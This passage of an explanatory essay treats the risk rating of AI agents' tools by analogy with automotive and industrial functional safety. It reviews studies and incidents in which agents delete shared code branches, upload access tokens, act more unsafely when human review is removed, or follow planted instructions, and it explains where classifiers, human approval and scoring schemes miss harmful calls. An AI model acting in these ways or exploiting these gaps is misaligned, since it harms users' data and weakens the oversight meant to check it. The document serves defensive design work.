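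In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speeds. Pilots assessed the hazards again in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the same classification. But none of the hazard tests covered the combined alerts, so the reassessment could not reveal the error. The agency recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop better methods to check assumptions about pilots. The FAA and industry had already reported in a joint 2002 study that no method existed for estimating the likelihood of human error with a particular system.

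A company can make the same mistake when it tests whether staff will notice an agent's wrong deletions. If a colleague removes five records and asks the team to find them, the team has one problem to solve. In a real incident, the deletion might also break the billing system and the website, and staff would face a dozen alerts that don't mention the agent. A drill gives better evidence for a controllability rating of C1 or C2 if it starts from the fault and includes the failures and alerts that follow.

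### General Motors' ignition switch

In the early 2000s, General Motors (GM) fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. GM's specification required a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the key out of "Run". According to the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), which GM admitted was accurate, the supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the switch was below this torque, and the engineer in charge approved it anyway. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that a Cobalt stalled on a GM test track in 2004 when the driver's knee grazed the key fob. When the key slipped out of "Run" on the road, the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes.

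GM's engineers knew about the stalls but did not consider them a safety problem. GM later commissioned a report on the delayed recall from the lawyer Anton Valukas. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, quotes the report's finding that staff thought a driver could still control a stalled car and steer it to the roadside. This is an informal and generous controllability rating. GM Authority (2014), a news site about the company, quotes the report's conclusion that GM therefore treated the switch as a matter of "customer convenience".

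That category changed how GM evaluated the possible repairs. Valukas told a congressional hearing in June 2014 that staff judged them by price because they did not see a safety issue, according to the transcript in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). GM rejected the fixes proposed in its first engineering inquiry as not "an acceptable business case" and closed the inquiry in March 2005 without action. It also turned down a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car and prevented many of the shutoffs. The Cobalt's performance manager objected that a sudden loss of power steering and brakes could be dangerous and that cost should not decide the matter.

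Even that manager was not thinking of the airbags, which might not inflate in a crash if the key was out of "Run". Anton Valukas told a Senate committee it was amazing that the engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand this (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). The chairman of the House hearing said that GM did not make the connection between the airbags and the key's position until 2009. The engineers had therefore misjudged severity as well as controllability, since a driver who failed to reach the roadside might crash without a working airbag.

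GM recalled the first cars in February 2014. By September 2015 it had acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have stopped the front airbags from inflating, while IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports at least 124 deaths linked to the faulty ignitions. Slides published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) show that GM estimated a safety recall would cost $14.2 million with inserts that made the keys less likely to turn, or $37.7 million with new switches.

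An unrecorded change slowed the investigation. In 2006, the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a version that was harder to turn, but kept the old part number. Investigators could not understand why accident figures differed so much between model years whose switches were supposedly the same. In 2013, an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer found the answer by taking switches apart and comparing them. An MCP tool whose behaviour changes while its name and description stay the same causes a similar problem for anyone investigating an agent's errors.

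It is disputed whether GM's staff sincerely believed that stalls were safe. The Center for Auto Safety accused Valukas of constructing a corporate defence against criminal charges. It noted that GM had recalled two other models for stalling in May 2004, months before the first Cobalt inquiry, and that all 76 owners surveyed by the regulator, NHTSA, had called stalling a safety hazard. This is strong evidence that senior people at GM knew stalling could be a safety defect, but it does not show what the Cobalt's engineers believed. The later delay was due to concealment. The U.S. Department of Justice found that some staff knew from the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, and GM concealed the defect for about 20 months.

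### One fault with several effects

Roughly speaking, GM made an optimistic controllability rating and failed to revisit it after a change. It kept the switch in the "convenience" category as complaints and then deaths accumulated. Boeing did reassess MCAS after the 2016 revision, but reached the same conclusion.

In both cases, the analysts considered one effect of a fault and missed others that made the emergency harder to survive. Boeing asked whether pilots could handle a moving stabiliser, but the sensor fault that moved it also set off many cockpit alarms. GM asked whether drivers could steer a stalled car, but the switch that stalled it also disabled the airbags. We can't tell from two famous accidents how often ratings are too optimistic, because nobody investigates the optimistic ratings that never led to harm.

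PocketOS lost its backups in the same way, because they were on the same volume as the live data. For every C1 or C2 rating, the rater should therefore name whatever makes recovery possible and check whether the same fault could disable it. For the customer database, the rater should check whether the agent's account can reach the backups and whether the deletion could break the system that would alert staff to it.

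### Language models as raters

A company with many tools may want a language model to do the rating. Wu and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 of their cases. Each model received the driving situation and three worked examples. It then described the hazard and rated severity, exposure and controllability, which together determine the ASIL.

The main score is *macro-F1*. For each level, F1 combines precision (P), the share of events the model put at that level that belong there, and recall (R), the share of events that belong at that level that the model put there.

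F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the levels' F1 scores, from 0 to 1, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. Suppose half of a set of events are QM and the rest are spread over levels A, B and C. A model that rates every event QM is right half the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.17, because its F1 is 0.67 for QM and 0 for the other three levels.

The best macro-F1 for the ASIL was 0.261, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which chose the right level in 41.5% of cases. The best scores on the separate factors were 0.514 for severity, 0.318 for exposure and 0.216 for controllability. The researchers also wrote a few simple rules to compare with the models. The rule for controllability gives C2 if there is no driver or the other road user is too close, and C0 otherwise. It scored higher on controllability than 13 of the 18 sets of results from nine models, each prompted in two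 ways.

In one case, a car is slowing down from 40 km/h as a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated controllability C1 because the driver has room to react, which gave ASIL B. The model assigned the same severity and exposure but chose C3, which raised the level to ASIL D. The researchers think its rating mainly reflected how bad the collision would be and didn't account for the distance. This error is on the cautious side, so it would waste money without putting lives at risk.

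Other errors underrated the risk. The most dangerous was rating events at levels A to C as QM, which leaves a real danger without a special safeguard. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering, the share of these events wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For level C, the highest in the collection, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

Written reasoning often improved overall accuracy at the same time. At least six of the nine models chose the right level more often with it, and one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 went from 23.7% to 53.3%, the highest accuracy in the study. This is probably because QM is common in the collection, so a model that answers "QM" more readily gets more cases right while missing more of the dangerous ones. A company that tests a model on the company's own past ratings should therefore count the false QMs separately. Written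 reasoning made the ratings less safe in this test, although it has the advantage that a reviewer can read it.

Wu and colleagues conclude that current models are better suited to exploring hazards and drafting documents than to rating risk. Their scores only partly support this. Most of the models named nearly all the people at risk, but the best score for explaining how the malfunction leads to the hazardous event in its particular setting was 0.20 out of 1. One model described a "straight" road where the engineers described a downhill one, although the printed scenario does not mention a slope. The controllability rating depends on details such as slope and distance. In the study by Li and colleagues, the models similarly lacked context because they rated agents' tools from brief descriptions.

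Wu and colleagues did not test the strongest current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. They tested no Claude model, and nothing from OpenAI later than GPT-5.5 or from Google later than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Newer models may well score higher. The collection also covers only one malfunction in cars, so the results don't show how well any model would rate a deletion tool.

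Having an engineer check the model's draft may not solve the problem. Siddique describes four ways in which a draft can narrow the engineer's thinking:

- The engineer looks for hazards that fit the draft's categories.
- Checking what is on the page takes up time that could go into finding what is missing. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60% to 70% of the effort.
- An engineer who finds a hazard that the model did not mention may doubt the finding and drop it.
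- Managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the review.

Siddique's model multiplies these effects. If each one left an engineer with 80% of their ability to find hazards, all four together would leave 41%. No new measurements support the multiplication or the 60% to 70% figure, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Siddique cites better evidence for the general concern from a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

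The remedy takes so little effort that teams can adopt it without waiting for better data. Engineers can rate the events first and then ask the model what they have missed, or they can work separately from the model and compare the results. Either way, they judge controllability before they see the model's answer.

### Agents that judge their own actions

Some hosts leave the judgement to the agent itself, which has to recognise a dangerous call and hold back. Even an agent that recognises the danger may not hold back. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, built three tests from the same 328 records of simulated agents doing something risky:

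| Test | What the model has to do | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Judge a short description, such as an agent that deletes files to free disk space without checking whether they matter | Over 98% |
| Identification | Judge the full record of the agent's actions | 60.3% to 88.4% |
| Execution | Take over just before the risky step and continue safely | 4.8% to 25.6% |

The gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it is real but probably smaller than it looks. Every case in the first two tests is risky, so a model that always answers "dangerous" would pass them all. The execution test is biased the other way, because it uses only situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and a model passes only with the highest possible safety score. The models are also old, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 among the newest. Within this group, the gap was no smaller for more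 capable models.

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested 20 more recent models in *AURA-Eval*, which is unrelated to the AURA scoring scheme. They took 157 records of agents at work, stopped each one at a critical decision, and asked the model for its next thought and action. They then changed one feature of the situation at a time. In one example, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original version and a monitor in an intensive-care unit in the altered one.

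The researchers also varied whether the agent had a safe way to do what the user asked. The most capable models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of cases when a safe way existed, and in 26.8% to 40.0% when none did and the agent needed to stop, ask or suggest something else. Three language models judged which actions were safe. In a separate check, a panel of five models agreed with people on 78.6% of actions, so small differences between the tested models are unreliable. But the rate of unsafe actions rose for all 20 tested models when there was no safe way, and the increase is too large and consistent to be judging error alone.

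The result on oversight is the most relevant to controllability. The researchers took cases in which an agent had acted safely and removed the step where somebody could review or stop the action. With nobody to catch a mistake, controllability moves towards C3 and the agent ought to be more careful, but it acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases (52.3%). Some change is to be expected whenever a situation is altered, but when the researchers instead increased the number of people or things affected, only 14 of 78 safe cases (17.9%) became unsafe.

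In one of these cases, the agent at first held back from sharing customers' personal data with an outside party, but went ahead after the user authorised it in advance and became unavailable. Some people would say that the agent correctly followed its instructions. Either way, an agent's good behaviour in tests where a person is watching gives tool raters only weak evidence of how it will behave unattended.

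The most capable models generally acted more safely when their written reasoning treated the risk as a concern. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, acted unsafely about half the time even after describing the harm that could follow. The study tested only single decisions with no attacker, so it does not show how errors build up over a long task or how an agent responds to planted instructions.

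A separate check works better than relying on the agent to restrain itself. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the same model review each proposed action and send risky ones back. They also added a step that rewrote the situation as a short general description. GPT-4o passed 9.1% of the execution tests alone, 53.6% with safety instructions in its prompt, and 72.3% with the reviewer. The pass rate measures only safety, not how much useful work the agent still completed. A safeguard that fails in more than a quarter of these cases would not even reach SIL 1, which allows at most one dangerous failure in ten.

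## From risk level to safeguards, and when to rate again

The level B rating for the customer database has no effect until someone builds a safeguard to match it. Neither ISO 26262 nor IEC 61508 lists safeguards for agents' tools, so the following table is a proposal based on their logic. Each level adds to the safeguards of the levels before it.

| Level | Safeguards to add | Evidence that they work |
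|---|---|---|
| QM | Logging of every call, with its arguments and result | Somebody can reconstruct last week's calls from the log |
| A | Narrower permissions: an account that reaches only the data and actions the task needs | A tester uses the agent's own credentials to try forbidden actions, and every attempt fails |
| B | Staged or delayed effects: deleted records go to a holding area, and e-mails wait before they leave | In a realistic drill, staff find and reverse an error before the delay runs out |
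| C | Enforcement outside the model: ordinary code refuses calls above a fixed limit, and a person approves the few exceptions | Testers submit enough harmful calls to support the required failure rate, and hide some among the approver's real requests |
| D | Removal of the tool: the agent drafts a request, and a person carries it out in another system | No credential, shell or other tool gives the agent a second route |

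If work at level D requires the tool, ISO's rule for splitting a level suggests using two independent level B safeguards. A tool that nobody needs should be removed whatever its level, since removal is the safeguard that takes the least effort.

For the customer database, level B means that deleted records stay in a holding area that the agent's account cannot empty. For the search tool, level C means that ordinary code checks everything that leaves the company, including calendar invitations. A delay helps with a leak only if somebody looks at the message before it goes out.

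The evidence gets harder to collect as the level rises. In the SIL 2 example, the safeguard may miss at most one harmful call in 200. To be 95% confident that it meets this target, testers need about 600 varied harmful calls in a row without a miss. A target of one in 20,000 takes about 60,000 calls. Permissions need far less testing, because an inspector can read them, and a database that enforces them refuses every deletion from an account without the right to delete. Simple safeguards therefore suit the high levels better, because nobody could run enough tests there on a complicated one.

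### Why the model's own caution is not enough

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction such as "ask before you delete anything", and some evidence suggests that current models are hard to manipulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, in which planted instructions tried to make coding agents leak data or commit fraud. With no other safeguard, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. That rate would fall in the SIL 3 band on the per-demand scale.

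A company should not claim SIL 3 on this basis. Trajectory Labs ran only 72 scenarios, ten times each, and the attacks originally targeted an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who tuned the text to the model in use could do better. The result also depends heavily on the model. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access.

Many harmful calls involve no attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's own log, in which an agent deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness. In another type of failure, the agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, so deleting it looks harmless. The same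 mistake causes the harmful call and removes the agent's reason for caution, so the model's caution cannot count as a separate safeguard against that mistake.

### Why a second model may fail with the first

A second model can review each call before the host runs it, but the two models will not fail independently if both read the same malicious web page.

Anthropic designed the reviewer in Claude Code, its coding agent, with this in mind. The reviewer is a *classifier*, here a language model that decides whether to block or allow a call. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. The explanations could lead it to a bad decision, for example through a statement that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and the outputs can contain an attacker's text. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse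 on a test of overeager actions.

Because of this restriction, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job number, the classifier cannot tell whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up. The classifier and the agent can also still fail for other shared reasons. At the time of Anthropic's description, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it may have missed some of the same problems as the Claude agent it was checking. This kind of reviewer is a useful extra layer at level C, but the fixed limit in ordinary code should still hold when the reviewer is wrong.

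### What human approval catches

Hosts differ widely in what they require people to approve. Majeed and colleagues describe one host, NextChat, that passes the model's request straight to the tool and only logs it. Another, ChatMCP, opens a dialog that the user has to answer before the request goes ahead. The most common arrangement, found in 40.0% of hosts, has logs and switches for enabling tools but no approval step. Only 32.3% have all three controls, and 16.4% have nothing except logs, which are enough only for QM in the table above.

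When there is an approval step, people approve nearly everything. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier post, and 97% according to its August 2026 post. Most requests are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

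Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had few consequences. A database administrator working with live data would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session might be partly because people who click quickly get through more prompts, but it is steep enough to worry anyone who plans to have an employee approve all forty of the customer-service agent's calls.

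The counts also suggest that a person makes up for few of a classifier's mistakes. The classifier let through 116 commands, and testers caught six of those, or about 5%. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, the testers should have caught about 16. Presumably some commands look harmless to both. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The combination still misses slightly more than one dangerous command in ten, so it falls just short of SIL 1.

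People seem to pay more attention to approval requests that are rarer and more substantial. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, although some of those users may just prefer a different approach. An approver at level C should therefore get only a few requests a week, each showing the database, the number of records and whether a backup exists outside the agent's reach.

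Users also remove approval steps over time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. An approval step that existed when a company rated a tool may be gone a few months later, even if no one has decided that the tool is safer.

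### Rating each call

If people can review only a few calls well, an automated system has to select those calls, and it can't do so from a static label. Several systems instead rate each call individually. Claude Code's "auto mode" is probably the most widely used of these. Anthropic made it the default for most individual and small-team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

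Auto mode runs read-only tools and edits inside the project folder without a check. Other calls go to the classifier unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows them. A quick filter, which Anthropic tuned to block too much, answers yes or no. If it flags the call, the model considers the same information again with written reasoning. Anthropic measured both stages:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
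|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage trades safety for fewer interruptions. For an agent that makes 5,000 deletion calls a year, false alarms would fall from 425 to 20, but the share of overeager actions that get through rises from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of these actions, so the true share could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

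Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action when it lacks context about the user's environment. That context could include which database is live. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

**A stored score and a call score.** Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeToolBench*, keep part of the static label and add to it. A language model scores each tool once, on the sensitivity of its inputs, the type of operation and how many people it could affect. The system stores this tool score, T. For each request, the model also scores the user's instruction (U) and the particular call (C), which covers its argument values and how well it fits the tool's purpose. The total is

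S = U + max(T + C)

where the maximum is over all the calls in the plan, so harmless steps cannot dilute a dangerous one. A plan that scores more than 10 out of a possible 27 needs confirmation.

With GPT-4o as the rater, this method detected 83.0% of risky requests that involved several applications and 80.7% of those that involved one. Asking GPT-4o directly whether a request was risky detected 71.5% and 70.3%. Without the stored tool score, the method's detection rates fell to 72.4% and 61.7%, which supports keeping a tool-level rating underneath the call-level one. However, GPT-4o also wrote the test requests, and the researchers discarded any that it scored below 7 out of 10 for risk, so the test is weighted towards dangers that GPT-4o recognises.

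Adding the points also has a weakness. A tool with the highest possible stored score gets 9 points. An instruction that seems harmless and not urgent, such as "Clear out the duplicates", adds only 1, and an unremarkable call adds 0. The total is 10, so the call runs without confirmation. An organisation that adopted the method would therefore need a separate rule for its most dangerous tools.

Tool calls that are acceptable individually can be dangerous together. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a risk budget of 20 points and deducts points for every step. Before a step, the system samples 200 possible outcomes, estimates how many points each would use, and takes a weighted average of the worst 5%. If that average exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the step and lets the agent try something else. After several failed attempts, it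 stops the task. This method multiplies computing time by 2.34.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents, Pan and colleagues report a miss rate of 3.93% and a false-alarm rate of 36.68%. Five rival defences have miss rates from 4.96% to 46.51% and false-alarm rates from 37.28% to 89.81%. The miss rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, but the false-alarm rate is actually the share of tasks that the agent failed for any reason. Each method's false-alarm rate equals 100% minus that method's task success rate elsewhere in the paper, and the same table lists a rate of 43.26% for an agent with no defence, which cannot raise an alarm. Pan and colleagues' method stopped most of the attacks without lowering task success, but the study does not show how often it would interrupt harmless work.

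**Signals inside the model.** Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict whether a tool call will be low, medium or high risk before the model writes it. Accuracy was 90.3% for GPT-OSS 20B and 88.5% for Gemma 3 27B, but macro-F1, which weights the three risk levels equally, was only 0.64 and 0.62.

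The gap arises because most calls are low-risk. For GPT-OSS, a probe that always answered "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time. The actual probe identified 24 of the 42 medium-risk calls and classified 17 of the 69 high-risk calls as low-risk. The results for Gemma were similar. The true tiers came from keywords, so the study tested whether the probe could predict a rough label, not harm. A company with access to the model's internals could use such a probe to choose which calls to examine more closely, but not to let calls through.

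### Setting limits for each task

The systems above judge a call when the agent proposes it. Another approach is to work out beforehand which calls a task should need. In *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), a language model writes a short policy for each request, using only the request, the tools' documentation and information that an attacker cannot easily alter. Ordinary code then checks every call against the policy. For a request to answer urgent work e-mails, the policy might allow messages to work addresses and forbid all deletion. A malicious e-mail that the agent reads later cannot change these rules.

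In a small test of 20 tasks, the agent completed an average of 12.0 with these task-specific policies and 14.0 with no restrictions. A fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion scored 12.2, but it did not stop the agent from forwarding confidential e-mails when a planted message contained a request for them. The task-specific policies blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent e-mails. The model can also write a bad rule. In the published example, a rule requires a reply's subject line to contain "urgent", which would block a reply headed "Server down".

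A policy written in advance cannot name a recipient whom the agent has yet to look up. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, solves this with rules that refer to earlier calls. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions, and can then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in the list. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the policies as without them. The researchers also checked which attacks the policies would still allow if an attacker fully controlled the agent. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, but only 62–85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks.

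These policies check whether a call belongs to the task, not how much harm it could do. If a user asks the agent to delete the wrong file, the policy allows it. Tiffany and colleagues leave confirming irreversible actions to a separate step, and a risk level could determine when that step applies.

A host can also hide dangerous tools until the task calls for them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a system that reveals a medium- or high-risk tool only if the tool lies on a short path to the goal and a trusted step has recorded the necessary authorisation. An agent that is summarising an e-mail never has the tool for sending one. The system thus takes the state of the task into account, unlike the filter by Li and colleagues, which limited risky tools whether or not the user had asked for them. When raters disagree about a tool's tier, the higher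 tier applies.

In tests with seven models, attacks triggered a high-risk call in 25% of trials when the host showed only the tools needed for the next step, and in none once it also required authorisation. The researchers wrote the benchmark, and the 25% is the share of tasks in which they had included a dangerous shortcut. In a further test with a simulated agent that obeys every instruction it can, attacks that forged the authorisation brought the rate back to 25%. In the benchmark, reading an e-mail is enough to confirm its sender as a recipient. If the sender is the attacker, that check could reveal the sending tool right after the agent has read the attacker's e-mail.

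### What per-call rating costs in predictability

Per-call rating is much less predictable than static labels. Under a shared budget, the host may allow an e-mail at the start of a task and refuse the same e-mail thirty steps later. A policy-writing model may produce different rules for two requests that mean the same thing. Users cannot learn what will cause an interruption, and an investigator has to reconstruct what information the rater had at the time.

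Much of the benefit is available without this loss. When a single argument separates harmless calls from harmful ones, ordinary code can check it, for example by enforcing a limit of ten records or a ban on public repositories. Such a check is specific to each call and gives the same result every time. For judgements that ordinary code cannot make, a sensible rule is to let a per-call rating add safeguards but not remove any that the tool's level requires. A classifier could then stop a suspicious deletion on the customer database, but could not let a deletion skip the holding area.

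### When to rate again

A rating describes one deployment at one time, so it needs an owner who will notice when the deployment changes. The owner should be the person responsible for the data or equipment at risk, such as the head of customer service for the customer database. The agent's developers supply the facts, but they should not set the risk level because they benefit from a low one. The owner also needs the authority to switch the tool off.

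| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| New version of the tool or server, or a return to an old one | Whether defaults and effects are still the same |
| New permission or credential | What else the agent's account can now reach |
| New tool in the session | Whether it brings in untrusted text or gives data a way out, including for tools with a low rating |
| New data | Severity, and whether backups cover the data |
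| Higher volume | The number of harmful calls to expect, even though the letter stays the same |
| Incident or near miss | The assumption that proved wrong, in every rating that relies on it |
| New model, classifier or approval rule | The evidence for the safeguard |

The last row is easy to overlook because a change to a safeguard usually looks like an improvement. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. On a fresh set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A company that relies on the classifier to catch one particular event could be worse off after such a change, so it should repeat its own tests after every update.

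Companies will have to detect most of these events themselves. For ordinary software components, developers can pin the version, and security advisories warn them about faults. Majeed and colleagues point out that MCP has no equivalent. Even finding out which servers a company uses is awkward, because hosts store their lists of servers under different file names, and only 30.7% of the hosts that use a file give it the most common name.

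A workable procedure has five steps:

1. The owner records each rating together with the facts it depends on: the tool's version, the account's permissions, the data, the other tools in the session, the monthly number of calls and whatever makes recovery possible.
2. A program compares this record with the live configuration every day and reports any difference.
3. Until the owner has dealt with the difference, the host holds the tool's calls for approval, or switches the tool off if its level is C or D.
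4. The owner re-rates the hazardous events that the change affects. A higher level applies at once, while a lower one needs new evidence and a second signature.
5. Every rating expires after a fixed period, such as a year, because some changes are too gradual to trigger a report.

Blocked calls are worth reviewing as near misses. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a call that the classifier blocked. Some of those calls will have been false alarms. If the owner has someone check a sample, the confirmed cases give a minimum for how often the agent attempts something harmful, a rate that was only a guess in the SIL calculation.
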